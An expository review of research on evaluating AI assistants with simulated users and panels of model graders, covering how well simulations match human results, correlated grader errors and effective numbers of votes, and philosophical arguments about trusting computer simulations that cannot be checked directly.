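| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

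People who consulted a model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out something the model needed, and only 7 of those 16 participants supplied more information later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full description. Participants then often failed to recognise the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct.

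People using the models performed worse than the models did alone, and simulated patients reproduced at most 57% of that gap. The simulated patients also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and medical problem, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated patients can show which medical problems people find hardest. They fitted a line that predicts people's success on each problem from the simulated patients' success. A slope of 1 would mean that the two rose together point for point. For the level of care, the slope was between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model, so a problem on which simulated patients did 10 points better was one on which people did only 2 or 3 points better. For naming conditions, it was between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated results did not predict people's success. These slopes are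 imprecise because each line rests on only ten problems, but the margins of error for all three naming-conditions slopes exclude 1.

The simulated patients came from a single short prompt and a model from 2024. A simulator with more information about how real patients talk might do better.

### Simulated students and writers

Most of the favourable evidence comes from simulators that had such information. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, each about a mathematics problem or a document such as an email or a blog post. The participants rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o extracted a profile of the person from each conversation, which could include what they understood, what they wanted from the document, and how they wrote and responded. GPT-4o then played that person in a new conversation with the same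 assistant and also rated the result.

Dou and colleagues compared these ratings with the participants' ratings for single conversations, for 27 groups of conversations (each assistant at each level of difficulty or for each type of document), and for whole assistants. The table shows rank correlations for a simulator without a profile and for one with the profile that worked best in each task.

| | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, profile |
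|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The main result is the correlation of 0.77 in the middle row. This is high given that the same grader reached only 0.83 on the real tutoring conversations, and a simulated conversation cost less than 3% as much as a real one. The values for single conversations are low partly because people differ from each other. When two participants worked on the same type of document topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed in 78.5% of cases.

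The profiles may have made the simulators look better than they would be in practice. GPT-4o extracted each profile from the real conversation that the simulation was supposed to match. A student who had worked with a poor tutor might seem confused or frustrated, so the profile could contain information about the tutor as well as the student. An evaluator testing a new assistant has no such conversation from which to extract profiles.

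The simulator ranked the nine tutors well even without the profile. Its messages were then about 90 words long, compared with 16 for real students, but its ranking still correlated at 0.97 with the students'. With only nine tutors, the difference between 0.97 and 0.88 is too small to matter.

Simulators that more closely resembled people also did not always match their ratings better. In document writing, adding a message-length limit to the full profile made it much harder for a grader to tell the simulator from a person, but lowered the correlation with people's ratings across the 27 groups from 0.70 to 0.64.

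The ratings also matched better than the students' answers did. Seven of the tutors appear both in the human study and in a later comparison that Dou and colleagues ran with simulated students. Among these seven, the share of correct final answers from simulated students has a rank correlation of about zero with the share from real ones. This evidence is weak because the problems were not the same and there were at most about 50 per tutor, but it doesn't support using simulated students to find out which tutor leads to more correct answers.

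### Models trained to act as users

Developers train chat models to give thorough, orderly and helpful answers, which may be why the simulated users they play are so patient and articulate. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead used about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to train a small Llama model to write the user's next message, given a short summary of what the user wanted. The model also learned when to end the conversation, which chat models prompted to play a user rarely do.

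The result, UserLM-8b, resembled real users more closely than prompted chat models did on several measures. Its opening messages were as varied as people's, and it was better at predicting users' messages in a dataset it had not trained on. Naous and colleagues also found that models that were better assistants were worse at simulating users. In the τ-bench study, stronger models were reliably better at playing the customer only within the GPT family.

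GPT-4o's success rate in coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when the simulated user was UserLM-8b instead of a prompted GPT-4o. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they did not have people attempt the same tasks, so the result shows only that UserLM-8b is harder to help than the prompted GPT-4o.

A simulated user can make a task harder for reasons that have nothing to do with real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* included four specially trained models, one of which, UserLM-8b, scored 62.0 on the index, below most of the prompted models. It gave nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details per turn as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. GPT-5.2 succeeded less often with all four trained models than with people. The researchers attribute this to the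 trained models struggling to follow τ-bench's detailed instructions, which are very different from the short summaries UserLM-8b had learned from. Prompted simulators mostly gave a success rate that was too high and trained ones a rate that was too low, but the true rate is not necessarily midway between them.

### Satisfied customers whose tasks failed

These comparisons all depend on what counts as a good result. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) examined whether satisfaction and task success agree. They ran 14 models from six providers on τ²-bench with simulated customers, testing most models at two temperatures, for a total of 25 configurations and about 3,700 conversations. Three people then read a sample of 150 conversations and rated how satisfying the service was.

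The readers agreed well with each other, but their ratings did not predict whether the task had succeeded. Of the 40 conversations they rated as satisfying, 23 (57.5%) had failed, nearly the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. In a separate test with deliberately weakened assistants, one conversation that broke off mid-task received the highest human rating of any weakened version, 4.6 out of 7.

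These people judged as readers, and might have judged differently as customers who wanted something themselves. The tutoring conversations in *SimulatorArena* suggest otherwise. Bodhwani and colleagues looked at 31 conversations that students had rated 8 or higher. In 12 of them (39%), the student had reached a wrong answer, compared with about 34% across the whole collection.

Participants in the τ-bench study also disagreed with the benchmark's scoring program. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as passed. Sometimes both judgments can be reasonable. If a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids and the tested model correctly refuses, the program gives the model full marks, but the customer may consider the task unsuccessful because they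 didn't get the refund. In other cases one side is wrong, since a customer might not notice that the model changed the wrong order, and the program might reject a valid solution that its designers had not foreseen.

A sound check of the outcome is therefore better evidence of a model's capability than user satisfaction is. Satisfaction measures how the service feels to use, so an evaluator who needs to know both has to measure both. Selecting models by satisfaction alone could favor one that is pleasant to use but gets the task wrong.

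A grader given the policy and the tool calls did much better than the satisfaction ratings. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all the conversations it judged. It also ranked the 25 configurations in nearly the same order as the outcome check did (rank correlation 0.94).

### The right order with the wrong success rate

A simulated customer that is too cooperative to the same degree with every tested model gives the wrong success rates but the right ranking. To see when unequal errors spoil the ranking, write $h_i$ for model $i$'s success rate with people and $s_i$ for its rate with simulated users, and split the difference into an error $b$ that is the same for every model and an error $e_i$ specific to this one:

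$$s_i = h_i + b + e_i.$$

The shared error $b$ cancels in a comparison. If model $i$ is better than model $j$ with people, the simulation therefore puts them in the right order as long as

$$h_i - h_j > e_j - e_i.$$

Suppose three models have these results:

| Tested model | With people | With simulated users | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 63% | +13 |
| B | 60% | 77% | +17 |
| C | 63% | 75% | +12 |

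Every simulated success rate is at least 12 points too high. The simulation still correctly ranks A last, because A trails the others by at least 10 points and the errors differ by at most 5. But it wrongly ranks B above C, because it overestimates B's success rate by 5 points more than C's, and C's real rate is only 3 points higher than B's.

Correlations do not reveal an error shared by all the scores, just as they do not reveal a grader's severity, so the high correlations in *SimulatorArena* do not show that any assistant's average rating was right. A high correlation across models of very different quality is also weak evidence that simulated users can rank models of similar quality. Real users gave seven of the nine writing assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82 and rated the other two clearly lower. Simulated users with full profiles identified the two weak assistants, which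 produced a linear correlation of 0.93, but they did not reproduce the order of the other seven, so the rank correlation was only 0.37.

Bodhwani and colleagues found that changing the simulated customer lowered the average success rate of 12 versions of one assistant from 47% to 27%, but largely preserved their ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They tested the versions, some of them deliberately weakened, first with τ²-bench's usual simulated customer and then with six types of customer who differed in patience, cooperativeness and assertiveness. Without conversations with real customers, we can't tell which average is closer to the success rate real customers would have.

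They also found that when two of the 25 configurations differed by less than 10 points in verified success, the grader ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for larger differences. They tried to correct the grader by weighting the customer types differently so that its scores better matched human ratings. This improved its ranking on the data used to choose the weights, but not on a type of customer they had left out.

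Both the grader's scores and the verified success rates in that study come from conversations with simulated customers. The correlation of 0.94 therefore shows that the grader can replace the outcome check for coarse comparisons, but not that the 25 configurations would rank in the same order with real people.

The direct evidence that simulated users rank assistants as people do comes from tutoring and document writing. Neither τ-bench study can show this for tool-using models, because people talked to only one model in each, GPT-5.2 in one and GPT-4o in the other. Extending the evidence to customer service would be expensive. Even repeating all 495 human conversations with a second model would reliably detect only differences of about 9 percentage points or more in success rate, and many leading models are closer than that.

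## Does agreement among several models make a result more credible?

Comparing tested models with real users takes hundreds of conversations, so evaluators often repeat the test with other models instead. They have several models grade the same answers or play the customer, and they are more confident when the results match.

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early case for using panels of models as graders. On six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large grader, showed less bias towards its own members' answers and cost less than a seventh as much.

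One argument for using a panel of graders is that their errors cancel. If nine graders are each right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem behind this in 1785. The other argument is that if a result stays the same when the grader changes, it cannot come from one grader's quirks.

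Both arguments fail if the graders make the same mistakes. When all nine are wrong about the same 20% of questions, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and swapping one grader for another does not change the result.

### What a second model can rule out

Philosophers of science call a result robust when several different methods produce it. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a conclusion shared by several models, each with different false simplifications, is "the intersection of independent lies". William Wimsatt later showed that if each of $n$ methods fails independently with probability $p$, all of them fail with probability $p^n$. For three methods that each fail 20% of the time, that is 0.8%.

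Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that Levins's models could not be independent, because he required them all to share a biological assumption. The objection is stronger for language models, which learn from much of the same text and then go through similar further training.

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that scientists rarely have independence of this kind and do not need it. In 1827 Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant jiggling in water. His later experiments were nearly identical to the first, so a flaw in one would often have affected the others, but each could still rule out a possible cause. Pollen from other plants also moved, so the unusual shape of the original grains was not the cause. Powdered minerals moved too, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support if it can rule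 out a rival explanation that the earlier methods had not. This requires the favoured explanation to predict the same result again and the rival to predict a different one.

Suppose a GPT grader ranks a GPT model first. The grader may favour its own family, but that explanation becomes much less likely if a Claude grader gives the same ranking. Alternatively, chat models in general may rate confident wrong answers too highly, and the GPT model may give more of them than the other models do. A Claude grader would then give the same ranking whether or not the GPT model is better, so its agreement, or that of ten more chat models, would add almost no evidence. An answer key, a program that runs the code or a human expert could show whether the GPT model is better or the graders share this bias.

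Climate scientists have a similar problem, because their models share assumptions and gaps. Parker's *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) examined several arguments for trusting a prediction on which current models agree, and found that none shows the prediction is likely to be true.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

Statisticians can express shared errors as a loss of votes. Suppose that each of $k$ graders has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two graders' errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

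$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\rho\right].$$

The same variance would come from a smaller number of independent graders, the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

As the panel grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$ and stops there.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine graders from seven model families. The graders read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine graders equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. An unlimited number of similar graders would be equivalent to 2.6.

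All nine graders were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one pair. Unanimous verdicts were therefore much weaker evidence than they seemed. The graders gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and that verdict was wrong on 29 of them (9%).

Some of these sentence pairs are hard, and people disagree about them too. Kohli accounted for this by comparing pairs on which people disagreed to a similar degree, and found that shared difficulty alone would have produced a correlation of only about 0.06. About half of the errors on the 51 pairs came from answering "contradiction" too readily, so the graders may share a broader idea of contradiction than most people have.

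The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other collections, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. This comparison is a little unfair to panels, since an evaluator without human labels does not know which grader is best. The average member was right on only about 67.5% of the first collection, so the panel protected against a poor choice of grader. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

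Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the panel to 32 models on the same three collections and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. The spread of the panel's verdicts matched the spread of the human labels about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two members made the errors more varied and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, even though the removed models were among the six most accurate and their replacements ranked 15th or lower.

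Ignoring shared errors also makes margins of error too small. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had a panel of ten graders (five open-weight models, each with two prompts) compare preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench. A hundred answer pairs yield 1,000 votes, but these are not 1,000 separate observations. When each vote was treated as a separate observation, the preferred answers came out significantly better in 79% of samples from one category of questions. Treating each answer pair as one observation lowered this to 52%. For mathematics, the two methods differed by at most two percentage points. The preferred answers were better according to the reference labels, so the mistake in this case was too much confidence in a correct conclusion.

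Panels can still help when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had up to six open models check database queries and accepted a query only if every model approved it. They ran the queries to find out which were correct. Small unanimous panels of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries and still accepted many correct ones, though the results depended heavily on which models were in the panel. The drop in wrong acceptances alone does not show that the models made independent errors, because under this rule even a model that rejected queries at random would reduce wrong acceptances.

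### Stronger models, more similar mistakes

Graders from different companies can still make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers adjusted for which company made each model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

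Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using CAPA, a measure designed to separate similarity from accuracy. Like Cohen's kappa, CAPA corrects for chance agreement, but it uses the probabilities that models assign to each option and defines chance agreement as the level expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

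Leading models from 2026 also make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate on 400 RewardBench pairs, with an error correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, the three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent graders. Although they come from different companies, their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

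But wrong reference labels could explain much of that 0.56. A very good grader makes few real mistakes, so many of its apparent mistakes may come from wrong labels, and every good grader will appear to make those same mistakes. If 5% of the labels were wrong, graders with a true accuracy of 97% and unrelated errors would appear to be 92% accurate, with a correlation of about 0.59. Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of wrong labels on their ten weaker graders, where it is small because real mistakes are so common. Wrong labels are a weaker explanation for the trend that Goel and colleagues found, since even Llama 3.1 70B answered only 51% of their exam questions correctly. Settling the question would require people to recheck the answer pairs that every strong grader seems to get wrong.

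Accuracy also matters, because a panel can have more effective votes and still be right less often. The three leading models had 1.4 effective votes, and their majority was right 93% of the time. On the same pairs, the ten weaker graders had 3.8 effective votes, but their majority was right only 60% of the time, with ties counted as wrong. Adding five weak graders to six leading ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below that of the best three alone.

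A different kind of grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares chat models with specialised grading models and reports that the chat models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. The cause could be shared training, or the human raters could have followed conventions the rubric did not state.

Shared mistakes matter most when the grader shares them with the model it is grading. Goel and colleagues had nine graders mark 39 models' written answers to exam questions. The graders had no answer key. Qwen 2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen 2.5 7B only 41%. Across all nine graders, the average correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the grader was 0.84. Part of that correlation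 is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate graders, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjustment for accuracy.

So a grader's preference for its own answers extends to models that make similar mistakes. A grader that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from any model, even without recognizing its style. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. Weaker models scored above their true accuracy, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the key, and stronger models scored below theirs.

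### What disagreement reveals

If agreement is weak evidence that a result is right, disagreement might still be a useful warning that it is wrong. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, tested this with simulated survey participants. Each simulator's estimate has three parts:

$$\theta_s = \theta_H + b + \iota_s,$$

where $\theta_H$ is the human value, $b$ is the error that all the simulators share, and $\iota_s$ is the error specific to simulator $s$. The specific errors average zero by definition, so the average estimate is wrong by exactly $b$. Disagreement between simulators depends only on the specific errors, apart from sampling noise.

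Suppose that 40% of Germans and 50% of Poles choose some answer, and three simulators estimate 58%, 60% and 62% for Germany and 68%, 70% and 72% for Poland. The simulators nearly agree, but their estimates are about 20 points too high in both countries. They still get the 10-point difference between the countries right, because each simulator's error is the same for both and cancels.

Zerhoudi tested whether disagreement among simulators identifies invalid estimates, using 60 questions from international opinion surveys, 12 countries and six simulators from four model families. The study counted an estimate as invalid if it was wrong by more than 10 percentage points, and excluded cases too uncertain to decide. It measured how often an invalid estimate showed more disagreement than a valid one (the AUC), where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.71 for estimates of the share of one country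 choosing an answer and 0.87 for estimates of the difference between two countries.

The simulators shared 58% of the error variance, and 65% of that shared part was the same in every country. Subtracting one country's result from another's removes the constant part but leaves the remaining shared error of both countries. If those errors are unrelated, the shared variance falls only to $2 \times 0.35 = 70\%$ of its earlier value. The average error accordingly fell from 19.9 points for single countries to 16.6 for differences.

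Human data from other countries removed more of the error. Zerhoudi estimated the average error for each answer in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. The mean error in those five fell from 0.194 to 0.129 (about 19 points to 13). Corrections taken from unrelated questions made the estimates worse. The correction that worked did not change how much the simulators disagreed, because it shifted all their estimates by the same amount.

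The AUC of 0.87 probably overstates how well disagreement among simulators identifies invalid results. Many survey answers are unpopular in every country, so simulators agree about them and any difference between countries is small. When Zerhoudi kept only the answer that the simulators chose most often for each question, the AUC fell to 0.61 for differences between countries and 0.35 for single countries, which means that estimates for single countries were more often invalid when the simulators agreed. Even with all answers included, sending the 20% of differences with the most disagreement to human respondents reduced the invalid share of the rest only from 63.7% to 54.8%.

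These are simulations of survey opinions, with no tested model and no task to complete. The algebra applies equally to graders and simulated customers, so disagreement among them cannot reveal an error they all share. The percentages do not carry over, because a capability test could have a much larger or smaller shared error. Zerhoudi cautions that researchers have to test whether a simulator's error is similar across the systems being evaluated.

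### Which comparisons survive a shared error

In a capability test, the tested models take the place of the countries. With one simulated user, a tested model's score was the human rate $h_i$ plus a common error $b$ and an error specific to that model. With several graders or simulated users, the specific error splits in two:

$$s_{mi} = h_i + b + c_i + d_{mi}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the error that all the graders or simulated users make about tested model $i$, and $d_{mi}$ is the remaining error of grader or simulated user $m$. A larger panel averages out $d_{mi}$ if its members' remaining errors are unrelated. Comparing two tested models removes $b$, but neither step removes $c_i$.

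An invented example shows how this can mislead a careful evaluator:

| Who plays the customer | Tested model A | Tested model B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 62% |
| Simulated customer 1 | 77% | 72% |
| Simulated customer 2 | 75% | 74% |
| Simulated customer 3 | 76% | 73% |

All three simulated customers score A above B, and their scores for each model differ by at most 2 points. But B scores 2 points higher than A with people. The 12-point error common to both models cancels in the comparison. Apart from that error, the simulated customers overrate A by 4 points and underrate B by 1, which is enough to reverse B's lead.

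An error that all the graders share, and that affects every tested model equally, does not change rankings or the gaps between models, but it does make success rates and claims about passing a threshold unreliable. Rankings are least reliable when the tested models differ in how much they resemble the graders, or when one is stronger than the graders and another is weaker. Comparing a model with human experts carries a further risk, because any shared bias toward model-written answers would favor only the model. Graders probably make more similar errors on two versions of the same model, but the true gap between those versions is often small too.

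To measure how much $c_i$ varies, the evaluator needs human judgments or another trusted standard for more than one tested model. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend checking each combination of grader and tested model against correct answers.

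## What justifies trust in a simulation whose results cannot be checked?

An evaluator who has neither correct answers nor human judgments to check against needs some other reason to trust a grader or a simulated user. Scientists who rely on computer simulations often have the same problem, and philosophers of science have argued since the 1990s about what could justify trusting a simulation's results.

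In the narrowest sense, a computer simulation is a program that works out step by step how a mathematical model behaves. Often nobody can solve the model's equations exactly, so the program divides space and time into small pieces and calculates an approximate solution.

Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, describes two invented scientists who trust their simulations for different reasons. Sam, a meteorologist, sees a forecast of 41 °C for his city in two days. He didn't build the forecasting system and lacks much of the specialist knowledge behind it, but he has seen it predict the city's high temperatures to within a few degrees almost every time in recent summers. Sarah, an astrophysicist, simulates how an undiscovered planet would affect the orbits of icy bodies beyond Neptune. She has no such record, but she trusts her results because Newtonian physics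 describes planetary motion very well and she has tested her program's calculations.

Parker thinks most scientists who use simulations are less fortunate than these two. The system may be too far away in space or time to observe, the question may concern conditions unlike any that people have measured, and the theory may be incomplete. A simulation of the climate in 2100 has all of these problems to some degree.

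### Techniques that earn credentials

Eric Winsberg argued in *Models of Success versus the Success of Models* (2006) that scientists often turn to simulation because they have little data, so comparison with the world cannot fully justify believing a simulation's results. A well-established theory provides some of the justification, but modellers also make many choices that the theory doesn't settle. For example, most clouds are smaller than the grid cells of a climate simulation, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas and adjust the numbers in those formulas.

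Winsberg argues that a model-building technique earns its own credibility by working repeatedly where people can check the results, and that this record is a reason to trust it where they can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) traces this idea to Ian Hacking, who observed that experimental results can stay stable while the theories around them change dramatically. Winsberg thinks simulation techniques gain acceptance gradually, as laboratory instruments and procedures do.

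His main example is artificial viscosity, a technique for simulating shock waves. At the front of an explosion, pressure and density jump over a distance that in ordinary air is usually less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The cells of a simulation may be a metre wide, so the jump falls between one cell and the next. Without some correction, the simulation turns too little of the air's motion into heat, and false ripples appear behind the shock.

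John von Neumann and Robert Richtmyer published a remedy in 1950. They added a term that makes the simulated fluid behave as if it were very thick wherever something is compressing it sharply. In a common form of the method, each cell that is being compressed gets an extra pressure

$$q = c^2 \rho\,(\Delta u)^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the fluid's density, $\Delta u$ is the change in its velocity across the cell, and $c$ is a number that the modeller chooses. If the velocity changes by 1 metre per second across a cell in smooth flow and by 300 at the shock, the extra pressure is 90,000 times as large at the shock. It spreads the jump over a few cells and supplies the missing heat. The simulated shock then moves at the right speed and leaves the right pressure behind it.

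No real fluid has this property. The strength of the effect depends on the width of the program's cells, which has nothing to do with air. Winsberg concludes that an assumption can be reliable without being even approximately true. This matters because many philosophers have argued that the success of a scientific assumption is a sign of its truth.

The encyclopedia mentions another of his examples, the "silogen" atom, an imaginary mixture of silicon and hydrogen. It lets a simulation of how silicon cracks join regions that are calculated with different theories.

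Winsberg adds that such a technique works only within a restricted scope and when skilled people use it. If $c$ is too small, the ripples return, and if it is too large, the simulation blurs real detail and heats gas that should stay cool. The record of artificial viscosity therefore supports only the claim that competent people who apply it to certain kinds of flow get accurate values for certain quantities.

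In a later book, Winsberg names three sources of a simulation's credibility: sound theory, the trained judgment of scientists, and sound computational techniques. Fields (2014), in *When Simulations Conflict*, doubts that these are enough, because two simulations can have all three and still contradict each other. The example is a pair of well-built climate simulations that supply data for predicting where an insect pest, the pea leafminer, could live in North America. In some cases the predictions conflict drastically, so they can't both be right. Fields would also require similar results from simulations built in different ways, although such agreement cannot reveal an error they all share.

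Winsberg can partly answer this objection with his proviso. A climate model's techniques may have a good record for simulating average global temperature but hardly any for simulating an insect's habitat. This answer helps only if scientists can tell which uses are outside a technique's scope before it fails.

### Is this a new problem?

Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss argued in 2009 that simulation raises no new question about knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they divided the problem into two questions. The first is whether the model describes its target well, which philosophers already ask about models in general. The second is whether the program solves the model's equations accurately enough, which is a question for mathematicians. Engineers make nearly the same distinction between validation, which compares the model with the world, and verification, which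 compares the program's output with the true solution of the equations.

Verification can provide strong evidence, without any observations, that a simulation solves its equations accurately. One method is to repeat the simulation with progressively smaller cells. Suppose the answer changes from 1.0400 to 1.0100 when the cell width is halved, and to 1.0025 when it is halved again. The second change is a quarter of the first, as expected if the error is proportional to the square of the cell width. If the pattern continues, the answer approaches 1.0000. The modeller then has good reason to think the equations' solution is close to 1, but no evidence about whether the equations are the right ones.

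Winsberg argued that three features set simulation apart. Modellers work downward from an accepted theory to a particular case. They rely on approximations, fictions and coding tricks as well as the theory. They cannot fully justify the results by comparing them with observations. Frigg and Reiss answered that pencil-and-paper models share all three features. Winsberg replied that simulation is new in combining them.

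His stronger reply is that the two questions often cannot be separated. In the 1950s, Norman Phillips simulated the circulation of the atmosphere. The results looked realistic for about four weeks of simulated time and then broke down, and shorter time steps could not prevent this. Akio Arakawa solved the problem in the 1960s by changing the calculation so that it conserved kinetic energy, although the real atmosphere loses some to friction. The false assumption compensated for an error in the solution method. If modellers choose equations partly to cancel such errors, checking the equations and the solution method separately may make both look bad even when the combination works.

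This dispute matters in practice whether or not simulation counts as new. If the two questions were separate, scientists could trust an untried simulation that combined a well-tested model with a well-tested solution method. Otherwise, the combination needs evidence of its own.

Other critics have objected to the word "validation". Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in 1994 that validity is a property of logical arguments, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and that applying the word to simulations encourages overconfidence. A simulation that has matched every observation so far may still fail to match the next one. They preferred to say that observations confirm a model to a greater or lesser degree.

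Engineers often define validation more modestly than the word suggests. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes a definition that makes validation a matter of degree, judged "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". Messick and Kane similarly limited the validity of psychological tests to a stated interpretation and use. The objection is strongest when someone calls a simulation "validated" without saying for what use.

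### Trust by default

Some philosophers think scientists can reasonably rely on simulations without first collecting evidence that they work. They draw on Tyler Burge's idea of epistemic entitlement, a right to believe something without having to justify it. Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, illustrates it with a driver who has a green light and assumes that cars on the other road will stop. The assumption is reasonable even though the driver knows nothing about the other drivers, their cars or that particular traffic light. It stops being reasonable if an approaching car is swerving or going too fast.

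Burge thought people have such an entitlement to rely on their senses, their memory and what others tell them, because almost all other knowledge depends on these. He extended it to mathematical proofs that use a computer. Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms (2014) applied a similar argument to simulations. They held that warrant passes to a simulation's results from the experts who build it, the methods they use and the mathematics behind those methods. Claus Beisbart (2017) likewise argued that scientists may trust simulations on the assumption that they work, much as people trust their senses or each other's word.

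The argument has some appeal because modern science depends on a division of labour. A climate simulation contains the work of many specialists, and no one could check all of it alone. If scientists had to check everything behind a result before believing it, they could believe very little.

Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, reject default trust in simulations and argue that Burge's account of computer proofs does not apply to them. On that account, a computer passes on a mathematical justification without adding anything to it, so someone who accepts the result has the same kind of reason to believe it as someone who works through the proof. A simulation adds approximations, adjusted numbers and physical measurements, each of which can introduce an error that mathematical reasoning alone would not reveal.

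Symons and Alvarado also deny that justified trust in a method automatically extends to an instrument built with it. We trust people to do mathematics well when they have shown that they can apply its rules, not just because the rules are sound. Similarly, knowing that the laws of optics are correct doesn't show that a particular telescope has a properly ground lens. Symons and Alvarado therefore require empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory for the simulation itself. They think we should doubt complex simulations by default, since these often contain new parts or combine old parts in new ways.

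A third group of philosophers, including Christoph Hubig, Andreas Kaminski and Michael Resch, base trust in a simulation on the modellers' skill in building it and interpreting its results. Symons and Alvarado reply that this doesn't distinguish scientists from people who consult an oracle, who can also point to a skilled interpreter and a long tradition. The difference has to come from evidence that the method gives correct answers.

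Parker compares a simulation to a medical expert. When a pathologist tells a patient that a tumour is benign, the patient learns that there is medical evidence for this conclusion without seeing or understanding that evidence. Users of a weather forecast similarly learn what the latest observations imply about tomorrow. Parker calls this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence exists. The same difficulty arises in both cases, because higher-order evidence supports the conclusion only if its source is reliable.

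Entitlement may explain why a member of the public can rely on a forecast from a national weather office. It is less convincing for the scientists who must decide whether the forecasting system is ready to use. Their checks make everyone else's trust reasonable, so they cannot cite that trust as their own reason.

### Reliable without being understood

Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result. He argued that many simulations are essentially opaque, meaning that no human could know all of these steps. Durán and Formanek accept this and try to justify belief in simulation results without requiring anyone to follow the calculations.

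One answer starts from Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, which isn't the case if an unreliable machine made the good cup by luck. The drinker doesn't have to know how the machine works.

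Durán and Formanek's "Grounds for Trust" applies reliabilism to simulations and calls the result computational reliabilism. It names four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, similar results from differently built models, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. Verification and validation are stronger evidence than expert opinion because they rest on mathematics, while experts' opinions can be idiosyncratic and are usually weak support alone. The paper's account of past success follows Winsberg's, and it warns that even a method with a long record of success can become unreliable when moved to a completely different field.

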